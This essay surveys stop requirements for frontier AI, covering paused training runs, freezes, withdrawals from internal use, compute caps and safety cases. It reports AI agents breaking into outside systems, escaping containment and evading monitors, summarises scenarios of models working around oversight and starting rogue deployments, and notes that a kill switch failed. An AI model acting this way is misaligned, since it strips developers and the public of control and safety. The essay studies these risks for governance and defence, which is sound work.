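# Halting AI training runs and internal deployment as the target of stop requirements

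## What can be stopped before an AI model is released

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend months building one before the public can use it. A stop requirement is a rule, in law or in a company's own policy, that requires a developer to be able to stop an AI system, or to stop it in stated circumstances. The rule can apply after release or before it, when only the developer has the model. A stop before release is known as a halt. The developer can decline to start a training run, pause a run under way, freeze the saved copies of a model, or withdraw a model from use by its own staff and systems. The effect of each step depends on how far the model's development has progressed.

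### From small experiments to release

Developers begin work on a new model by training many small ones to learn which ideas work at larger scale. They also generate artificial training data and train some models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending goes to the final runs that produce released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and 9.6 percent of it went to those final runs. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure money rather than calculations, but in each case most of the spending went to other work. A stop requirement at this stage would have to halt many short jobs on the developer's chips instead of a single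 run.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. This gradually sets its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run, and it periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume. Developers may rent the chips from another company. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that SpaceX rents out data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google. In such cases the developer controls the job and the data center's owner controls the machines, so either could in principle end the run. Hardly anyone depends on the model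 at this stage, but stopping the run could delay the company's schedule.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for a product. The training that follows is called post-training. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward. An RL run therefore includes a great deal of inference (running a trained model to produce output). Copies of the model write code and operate software tools while the run is still changing the weights.

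Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results satisfy them. The weights stay fixed during an evaluation, but the model is running, and if its tools connect to the internet, it can do damage outside the laboratory before it is offered to customers. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

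Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reserved it for systems available only to the developing organization. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) objected that this leaves out models that are sold to the public and also do the developer's most sensitive work. They defined the term by the model's task instead, covering AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the core infrastructure. Under the 2025 definition, a rule for halting internal use would lapse on the day the model was released, even if the model went on writing the code for its successor.

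Internal deployment can also begin before training ends. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), staff made increasing use of several snapshots of the model throughout late-stage training. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. Companies may keep some models internal permanently.

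Once a model is deployed internally, people and systems come to rely on it, so withdrawing it slows the laboratory's own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs, often under lighter safeguards than customers get. According to figures that Charnock and colleagues cite, Anthropic's staff became four times as productive on average with the model Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI were producing more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers worked.

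Releasing a model gives people outside the developer access to it. In a closed-weight release, customers send requests to the model but never receive its weights. The developer can still shut off the service, though doing so harms customers. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them.

### The four halts

Not starting a training run is the least disruptive halt because it interrupts no work. The chips it would have used sit idle or, more probably, are used for something else. The developer keeps its data, code and earlier models. When Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, its existing models remained available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Small experiments can also continue, and they may make the delayed run more productive.

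Declining to start a training run leaves a developer without a new model only if the run is pretraining, because an RL run starts from a model the developer already has in storage. OpenAI already had such a model when it kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller-scale training and evaluations going ahead in the meantime.

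Pausing a training run stops updates to one model's weights, so the model gains no further capability from that run but keeps the capability it already has. Staff can still load the latest saved checkpoint, test it, use it for work or start a separate run from it. Other runs continue unless someone pauses them too. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026, for instance, applied to RL on its latest models intended for deployment.

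Freezing checkpoints means keeping them but forbidding anyone to train them further or run them. A freeze closes the gap that a pause leaves open, and it doesn't require switching off any chips if the files are already idle in storage. The developer enforces it by changing who can open the files, so it covers only the copies the developer knows about. A freeze also hinders safety work, since researchers generally have to run a model to find out why it misbehaved. And it doesn't stop the next run from using what the company learned from this one, much of which is in its code, its data and the knowledge of its staff.

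Withdrawing a model from internal use stops inference. The developer shuts down the copies that serve its staff and automated systems, and the work those copies were doing moves to an older model or waits. The weights remain in storage, and training on them can continue. Many withdrawals will be partial. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used to improve later ones. The wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) does not rule out other uses of the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI instead stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Because RL consists largely of a model attempting tasks, stopping inference can also halt RL runs.

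It can also be hard to define what a withdrawal covers. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems lack the fixed versions that customers demand. Companies continuously retune these systems and connect them to one another, so an instruction to withdraw "the model" may leave several closely related models running.

### One model from start to finish

Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, starts work in January on a model called Heron. It runs small experiments until March, and stopping any one of them would be inexpensive and have little effect. The first stop that would matter is on April 1, when Northlake is due to begin pretraining on 50,000 rented chips and could decide not to.

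In May, after Northlake has started training Heron, its security team finds signs of an intruder in the storage network. Pausing the run would keep Heron from improving, but the intruder could still reach six weeks of checkpoints. Northlake has to secure those files, and freezing their use would add protection only if it also shut the intruder out.

Heron's pretraining ends in July and RL begins. In August, while RL continues, Northlake puts a snapshot of Heron into the coding tool its engineers use daily. In September an evaluation shows that Heron switches off activity logs when they slow it down. Pausing the RL run would leave the August snapshot writing code, quite possibly with the same fault, while withdrawing the snapshot would let the RL run continue, which may strengthen the habit. Freezing all of Heron's checkpoints would stop both uses, but it would also stop the investigation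 unless Northlake exempts the investigators. None of these measures would prevent pretraining for Heron's successor, which is due to start in October, partly on data that Heron generated, so to prevent that Northlake would have to decline to start the new run.

If Northlake releases Heron in November as a paid service, it can still suspend the service, pause further training and end its engineers' access to the model. But a full stop would then also disrupt customers who have built products on Heron. If Northlake publishes the weights, it can still do all of this, but copies of Heron will keep running elsewhere.

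### Who decides, and who must

A developer may halt by its own choice, because its own policy requires it, or because a government orders it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused by their own choice in 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks call for safeguards or a halt. It makes halts somewhat more predictable, although the company can usually rewrite it.

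Under a government order, the company would no longer decide whether to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). However, a government can only block what it knows about, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers know little about the systems companies use internally.

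The ability to stop is separate from the duty to stop, which comes from a rule that sets when a developer must act. Ability requires someone to notice the trouble, have the authority to act, and control the chips and the copies of the model. A developer could meet a requirement to be *able* to stop and never stop anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He states an ability and an intention to stop, but leaves the judgment with the company.

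OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 combines the two. When an automated monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nolan later described the pause as automatic, but in the company's August account, people have to make it. They cannot carry out this duty if no one flags the activity, and according to the same account, OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and inference that involved tools.

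### Where the views divide

Some people would apply stop requirements to training and internal use, while the developer still holds every copy of the model. Others would limit AI research as a whole. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing all AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Others would leave development unregulated and regulate release, following the older model of product law, in which duties begin when a product reaches the market.

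Much of the disagreement is about how much a company loses by pausing. A law can reasonably require a pause if the company can resume the run weeks later with little lost, but companies will resist or evade the rule if every halt lets a rival take the lead. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable," while Häggström considers a 14-day waiting period so short that it is nearly worthless and wants development to stop.

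The effect of a halt also depends on which activities it covers. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, so stopping one may not slow a company much if its experiments continue. A company may also be unable or unwilling to withdraw an internally deployed model that already does a large part of its research.

A halt may not last, because a developer can resume a paused run from its checkpoint. This makes the halt easier to accept but also easier to reverse under pressure. A stop requirement also needs legal or contractual authority over the developer before release, and someone outside the company who learns of the run in time. How far do existing laws, company policies and notice rules provide these?

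## The case for aiming stop requirements at training and internal use

The view that stop requirements should reach training and internal use rests on five premises:

1. Before release, one organization holds every copy of the model.
2. The model needs specialized chips, which are few and in known places.
3. No outside customer depends on the model.
4. Stopping the model costs more once the developer has released it.
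5. The model can already do serious harm before release.

Before release, a halt is feasible because the developer controls the copies and the chips, and it causes little disruption because the model has no customers. Both advantages last until the day of release, so they would equally support a rule that only blocked release. The reason to stop earlier is that a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it in house. If unreleased models turned out to be harmless, the case would be much weaker. If one of the other premises fails for some models or some kinds of halt, the case still applies to the rest.

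### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* states the harm premise most plainly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that testing before sale suits cars and toys because those products mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory, because thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model can pursue goals that nobody intended. METR therefore urges companies to test earlier, guard their weights better and "avoid developing models that their mitigations cannot safely handle."

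Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, described two ways internal use could lead to disaster. In one, a company loses control of a model it has given the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. When ethics reviews and human objections then obstruct its work, the model quietly works around them, and its success reinforces the habit. By the time anyone notices, copies of the model may be running throughout the company and helping to build its successors.

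In the other scenario, the model obeys, and the danger comes from the few people who control it. An executive and a handful of trusted researchers could use a model far ahead of any public one to gain political power, even to stage a coup. Outsiders might not notice the model's progress, because it could come from better software alone, without new data centers. The company's own ability to halt offers little protection when the people who could order the halt are the ones misusing the model, so only someone outside the company could be relied on to stop them.

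Both scenarios assume that AI speeds up AI research. Stix and colleagues illustrate the speedup by supposing that better algorithms now cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that AI raises this to a factor of nine. At the current rate, ninefold gains take two years, so the rate of progress would double, though they call this a tripling. What now takes a year would take six months. A true tripling would bring 27-fold gains each year and compress a year's progress into four months. Either way, the company would have less time between models to notice a fault and stop.

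The damage from the incidents of 2026 fell far short of a coup or a lost company. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run in September and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second pause in three months and reported that it expected to "hit pause" again. So models can reach outside systems before release, and developers can halt when they do. The record so far supports halts for repair and investigation better than it supports either disaster scenario.

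Stix and colleagues recommend five measures that companies could adopt without a new law. Companies would extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test each model beforehand for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. They would set rules on which staff and AI systems may use the model, and for what. An internal team would run the tests, and an independent board would decide whether the company may use the model internally. Companies would share the results with cleared staff and government agencies. They would also draw up disaster plans with governments in case the other measures failed, and ideally a government agency would hold these plans.

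A refusal by the board would amount to a halt, although Stix and colleagues concede that a company may be able to overrule or disband such a board. The board could refuse only once there was a model to deploy, so Stix and colleagues' recommendations support stopping internal use more than stopping training. METR's argument about theft better supports stopping training. Someone can still steal a model's weights after a run stops, so a company that cannot protect them would have to stop before the model became worth stealing.

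### Why internal use matters more than its size suggests

Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment is upstream of release. A company that has a model design experiments and write training code is using it to shape the next model, including the one the public will get. They also compare the conditions under which the two kinds of deployment typically take place:

| | Public deployment | Internal deployment |
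|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters and usage limits | Fewer safeguards; some "helpful-only" versions comply with any request |
| Permissions | Metered, logged access through a fixed interface | Staff can change the model's instructions and tools; the model may run code and call on other AI systems |
| Work | Services for customers, with little access to private data | AI research, company strategy and analysis of user data |
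| Outside scrutiny | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors | Whatever the company chooses to disclose |
| Boundaries | Distinct products with stable versions | Systems that change continuously and split into variants |

Outsiders have had to infer much of this. Stix and colleagues described their account of weaker internal safeguards as speculative. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that "helpful only" versions of its Mythos Preview model existed alongside the standard one during training. This confirms the practice at one company but leaves open how widely staff could use those versions and what else restrained them.

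The upstream argument is that a company could withhold a faulty model from the public and still pass its faults on to a successor, which a stop at release cannot prevent. Delaney and colleagues describe how a rogue employee or model could poison the artificial data that a company uses for pretraining, or corrupt the AI systems that grade a new model during training. This risk is a strong reason to include internal use in a stop requirement, even though most legal duties still begin at release, as Kwon and Casper also find.

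### Who holds the copies

Powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Halting copies spread over several data centers takes longer and requires a good inventory, but one developer still has authority over all of them. If the developer rents its chips, a stop requirement would also have to bind the cloud host, or require the developer to secure a contractual right to shut down. With rented chips, the first premise has to be about control rather than possession. Cloud hosting arrangements also tend to multiply after release. For example, customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can all use Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

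A developer has no control over a stolen copy of a model's weights, and the thief can train away the safety measures. Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, so the risk of theft is no reason to wait for release. The risk does weaken the case for relying on a late pause or a freeze, because neither affects the thief's copy, and it strengthens the case for not starting a run.

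A model might also set up copies of itself. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the nonprofit METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly could start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation, because they could redact information and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it.

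Existing monitoring may miss such agents. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. OpenAI has said that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," which would not have to wait for staff to decide. But when an OpenAI model escaped its training environment in September, the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

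Of the ways a developer can lose control of the copies, evasion by the model most weakens the argument, because the halt would fail when the company needed it most. Waiting until release would not help, since the same agent would then have more users and more connections to the outside. Evasion weakens the case for relying on a halt late in development, but not the case for blocking a run before it starts, when there is no agent yet to resist being stopped.

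### Chips in known places

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat chips as the main point at which governments could intervene. They discuss a worldwide halt, which is far more ambitious than stopping one company's run, but both depend on finding the hardware. They judged that governments could track chip shipments and inspect data centers without any new technology. Hardware that would let chips verify their own location did not yet have working prototypes.

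A tracking system can be technically ready before anyone has built it, and Barnett and colleagues urged governments to begin international tracking soon. A developer and its cloud hosts know where their own chips are, but a government may not. The premise therefore holds well when a company carries out the halt itself, but when a government orders the halt, the premise holds only where the company has declared its data centers or inspectors have found them.

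The number of chips needed also depends on the activity. Pretraining a frontier model takes so many that it is hard to hide, while one copy of the finished model can run on far fewer. Better algorithms can lower the number needed further. The argument from chips is therefore strongest for pretraining and weaker for small RL runs and internal use, where a stop requirement has to rely more on the company's own records.

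### Customers, staff and the cost of waiting

Stopping a model is harder after release, but a developer can evidently still shut off a closed-weight model within hours, even when customers are using it. At about 5:30 p.m. on a Friday in June 2026, the White House told Anthropic that its Fable and Mythos models would fall under export controls. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced that Fable would be available again from July 1.

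The customers bore much of the disruption. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Who pulls the plug* that businesses outside the United States could lose an AI system they relied on for their operations. Release therefore makes a closed-weight model more disruptive to stop, but it makes an open-weight model impossible to stop fully. The premise that models become harder to stop after release best supports halts before an open-weight release.

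Stopping the use of a model can also cause serious disruption before release. Axios reported that the June order had immediate effects inside Anthropic, where many foreign-born employees needed the models. A company may depend on its models more than any of its customers do, which weakens the case for withdrawing a model from internal use. This dependence matters little when the decision is whether to start a new run or pause one whose model nobody uses yet.

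There may also be little time between internal use and release. Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI gave outside evaluators only three weeks with GPT-5 before its release. A regulator that needed months to decide would miss that period. Delaney and colleagues also expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up their research, for fear of helping competitors. That would leave more time for a halt before release, but also more time for staff to become dependent on the model.

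### What an outsider would need to know

To give outsiders a view of internal models, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose four categories of information:

- Capabilities, including how the models differ from public ones and what share of the company's inference they use.
- Usage, including their tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training code an expert reviews.
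- Safety mitigations, including monitoring and the results of attempts to defeat it.
- Governance, including who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behavior.

Charnock and colleagues list four disclosures that companies should make first: differences in capability, the safeguards in place, the share of changes to the training process that human experts review, and the planned response to worrying behavior, which comes closest to a stop plan. They gave lower priority to the number of active internal deployments and how long each had been running. That may be sensible for judging risk, but for a halt this inventory matters more than most of the other disclosures, because without it nobody outside the company can confirm that it has stopped everything it was supposed to.

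Charnock and colleagues would have companies report every 90 days, and sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use could have fallen entirely between two scheduled reports, leaving the company to decide whether the change was significant enough to report. Delaney and colleagues recommend a more specific rule, under which a company would report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That moment can be hard to identify because, as Kwon and Casper observe, a model may move gradually from experiments into daily work. A developer could also understate the danger in its reports unless outsiders could examine the models.

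## The case for limiting research as a whole instead of single runs

A developer that halts one training run can continue nearly all its other research. Its staff can test new algorithms on small models, generate data and have existing models write code, so the next run uses better methods than the one they stopped. Some researchers therefore want to limit AI research as a whole.

Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Most algorithmic progress comes from the rest of the computing spent on research, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026). Large runs also contribute, because some methods work only at scale. Researchers could not have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Halting large runs would therefore slow research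 somewhat, but most experiments could continue.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model of how computing power affects an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power. Because computing power and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of time horizons in the model. This result depends on the contestable assumption that experiments limit algorithmic progress. The assumption rules out a runaway improvement in software on fixed hardware, which many supporters of a research limit fear.

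### Four options from the AI Futures Project

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter prompted the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, to publish *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes four options, ordered from easiest to hardest to carry out.

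The easiest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for itself. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for external inference, which means running existing models for customers, and to leave any other chips idle. An inspector would not need to judge which training runs were dangerous, because companies could not train frontier models at all. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause began, and their staff could find ways to run models more cheaply. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

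Those rules could set minimum shares of computing power for different uses. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. To keep companies from using the customer share for research, the group would bar them from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside. Auditors inside each company would check the shares, and the government would adjust the minimums as it measured how fast capabilities were rising.

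Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would largely avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results of work done on the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could use. But researchers might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

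As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could be allowed to train new models but use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This waiting period would be far longer than Anthropic's 14 days. It would delay when a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would probably get each model before the company's researchers did. The rule would slow development most if AI was speeding up research quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research that much would have less reason to object.

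The most ambitious option is to limit risk itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period leads to catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set level. In the group's example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation might cut to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that 40 percent among three companies over an 18-month transition, the example's figure for full-speed development, allows each company a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. If regulation lengthened the transition, the monthly limit would have to fall to keep the total at 40 percent. Even 1 percent a month is far above the limit in US aviation, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

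The group was confident that strict limits would be right once AI could fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that fell between 2027 and 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to impose such limits immediately.

### What a research compute cap would count

A research compute cap limits the total computing power a company may spend on AI research and development. In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would reduce work that makes models more capable to a set share of each company's computing power. They estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year.

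Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the kind of work, the user, the type of chip and the hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable would count against the cap, even if it also improved safety. This covers experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Serving customers would also count if the company later trained on the output. The company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

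Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with these example shares:

| Use of computing power | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap on research lets the company keep its chips in use and earn more from customers, so it may be easier to accept than a pause that leaves them idle. But a cap set as a percentage of computing power loosens as the company buys chips. If its computing power doubles, a 15 percent cap allows twice as many experiments.

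A company could evade a cap by keeping jobs out of the log, labeling research as customer service, or paying another firm to do the research and send back the results. It could also split into several companies, each with its own allowance. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry especially about outside computing and misclassified research, because a company can do either without intending to deceive anyone. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15 percent on research could be using 21 percent.

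Calero suggests subtracting the computing power used for inference from a company's total and comparing the remainder with the research it reports. This would not catch research disguised as inference, so Calero would also limit the size of any single training run, which is harder to disguise. A rule about single runs would therefore still be useful under a cap on research as a whole.

### Caps or safety cases

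Amodei's proposed law would instead block particular models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Such a law could require a safety case, an argument that convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. In August, the AI Futures Project considered a well-run safety-case system better than a cap set at a fixed share of computing power. A cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A company that catches a model trying to corrupt its successor should also withdraw that model, which a cap would not require.

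By the end of November, the group was arguing against relying on safety cases for now. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Regulators could also favor one company over another, which is harder to do with a numerical limit.

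Blocking models may also come too late. Westover compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. A thief could also steal a company's algorithms before the company had built anything an auditor would block. And a company that feared being blocked might avoid tests in which its model could misbehave, which would give the public a false sense of security.

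The two approaches can be combined. Lifland prefers caps but would still let the government block training, internal use and release, because even flawed official decisions seem better than leaving companies to judge their own risks. Calero would raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use to moving computing power away from research. In reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as roughly equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and recommends using both if politically feasible. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more effect in the long run.

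### An early pause and an international agreement

Lifland wants a pause to lead to a deal with China because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter. The AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and algorithms. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time.

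Pausing early is also meant to make an agreement more likely. Westover argues that a promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that accepts the disadvantages of pausing now shows that it is serious and leaves more time to negotiate. As a stopgap, Westover would accept a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a research compute cap. The cap could be zero, or it could be fixed at 10 percent of what companies were spending on computing at the end of 2026, so that it would not grow as they bought more chips. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

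Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, so it may have more room to slow down than a lead of a few months suggests. This advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. But it supports a cap better than a full pause, because American companies could not use the extra chips to speed up research during a pause.

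### Whether a pause gains the right time

Calero also wants to gain time but argues that a short pause gains it at the wrong moment. Preparation is most useful in what Calero calls a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous level for researchers to study the problem properly but have not yet reached that level. Suppose this window is two years away and will last one year. A six-month pause today would delay the window by six months, but it would still last only a year. Halving the speed of progress during the window would extend it to two years.

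The pause could even shorten the critical window. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so companies could train much stronger models for the same money once it ended. Calero calls this stored-up potential an overhang. If the burst of progress came during the critical window, there would be less time to prepare than without a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position.

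Calero therefore proposes graded limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Each company would face a hard cap on its yearly research computing and a tax that rose as it approached the cap. The cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, and the tax for social harms that grow gradually. Because models would keep improving, though slowly, a smaller overhang would build up than under a full pause.

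This argument works better against a short, early pause than against Lifland's, which is meant to lead to an agreement. The critical window may also have already opened if AI can automate software engineering by 2027. Calero accepts that a full pause could be right if danger is likely to appear abruptly and without warning, or if preparation would take too long for a slowdown to be enough. Caps can also waste time, because a constant percentage cap slows research most while models are relatively weak.

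### Harmless research and known faults

A research compute cap also restricts work that nobody has shown to be dangerous. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed limiting only automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. The government would set thresholds in advance, and companies that crossed them would have incentives to move chips and staff to customer services, safety research or society's defenses. Fist and Khan of the institute argue that this need not slow innovation overall, because the same resources could spread AI to other fields. Their approach would spare harmless research, but it depends on setting the thresholds correctly and noticing in time when a company crosses one. Both would be difficult because the science of risk assessment is immature, a problem that also concerns Westover.

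A company can also do more safety work without cutting capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by no more than one further percentage point. The AI Futures Project would do nearly the reverse and give customers a larger share. The regulator in Gan's model can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, so the result does not apply to a pause lasting many years.

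A halt is easier to justify when the evidence concerns the model being halted. OpenAI could resume its halted work piece by piece after the Hugging Face break-in, but a cap on research as a whole has no comparable point at which someone has fixed the fault and work can restart. However, although a break-in shows that a model is dangerous, a model that goes a month without one may still be unsafe. Westover cites the same break-in as evidence that continuing AI development at full speed is unsafe.

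## The case for leaving development free and regulating release

Halting individual training runs and capping research both restrict a company before it has a product. Under a third view, companies would be free to train and test models, and stop requirements would apply to the models they release. A company would have to be able to suspend a service or withdraw a dangerous version, but no law could make it end a training run. People hold this view for different reasons. Some academics support it indirectly, by arguing that society should defend itself against particular harms instead of relying on slower AI progress. Officials in the Trump administration and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia want few new rules at any stage.

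### Harm through use

AI affects the public mostly when people use it, since a model can help a criminal or mislead a patient only once they have access to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument along these lines in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society, rather than as something like a separate species. They expect AI to spread slowly and people and organizations to keep control of it. They worry less about losing that control than about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorism to business practices that deepen inequality. A stop duty at release would cover many of these uses, and slow adoption would give regulators time to notice problems.

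The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as an objective property of a model, because doing so favors technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedies. They are writing about human rights, not stop requirements. But if they are right, a regulator who examines a half-trained model lacks much of the relevant information, including who will use the model and for what.

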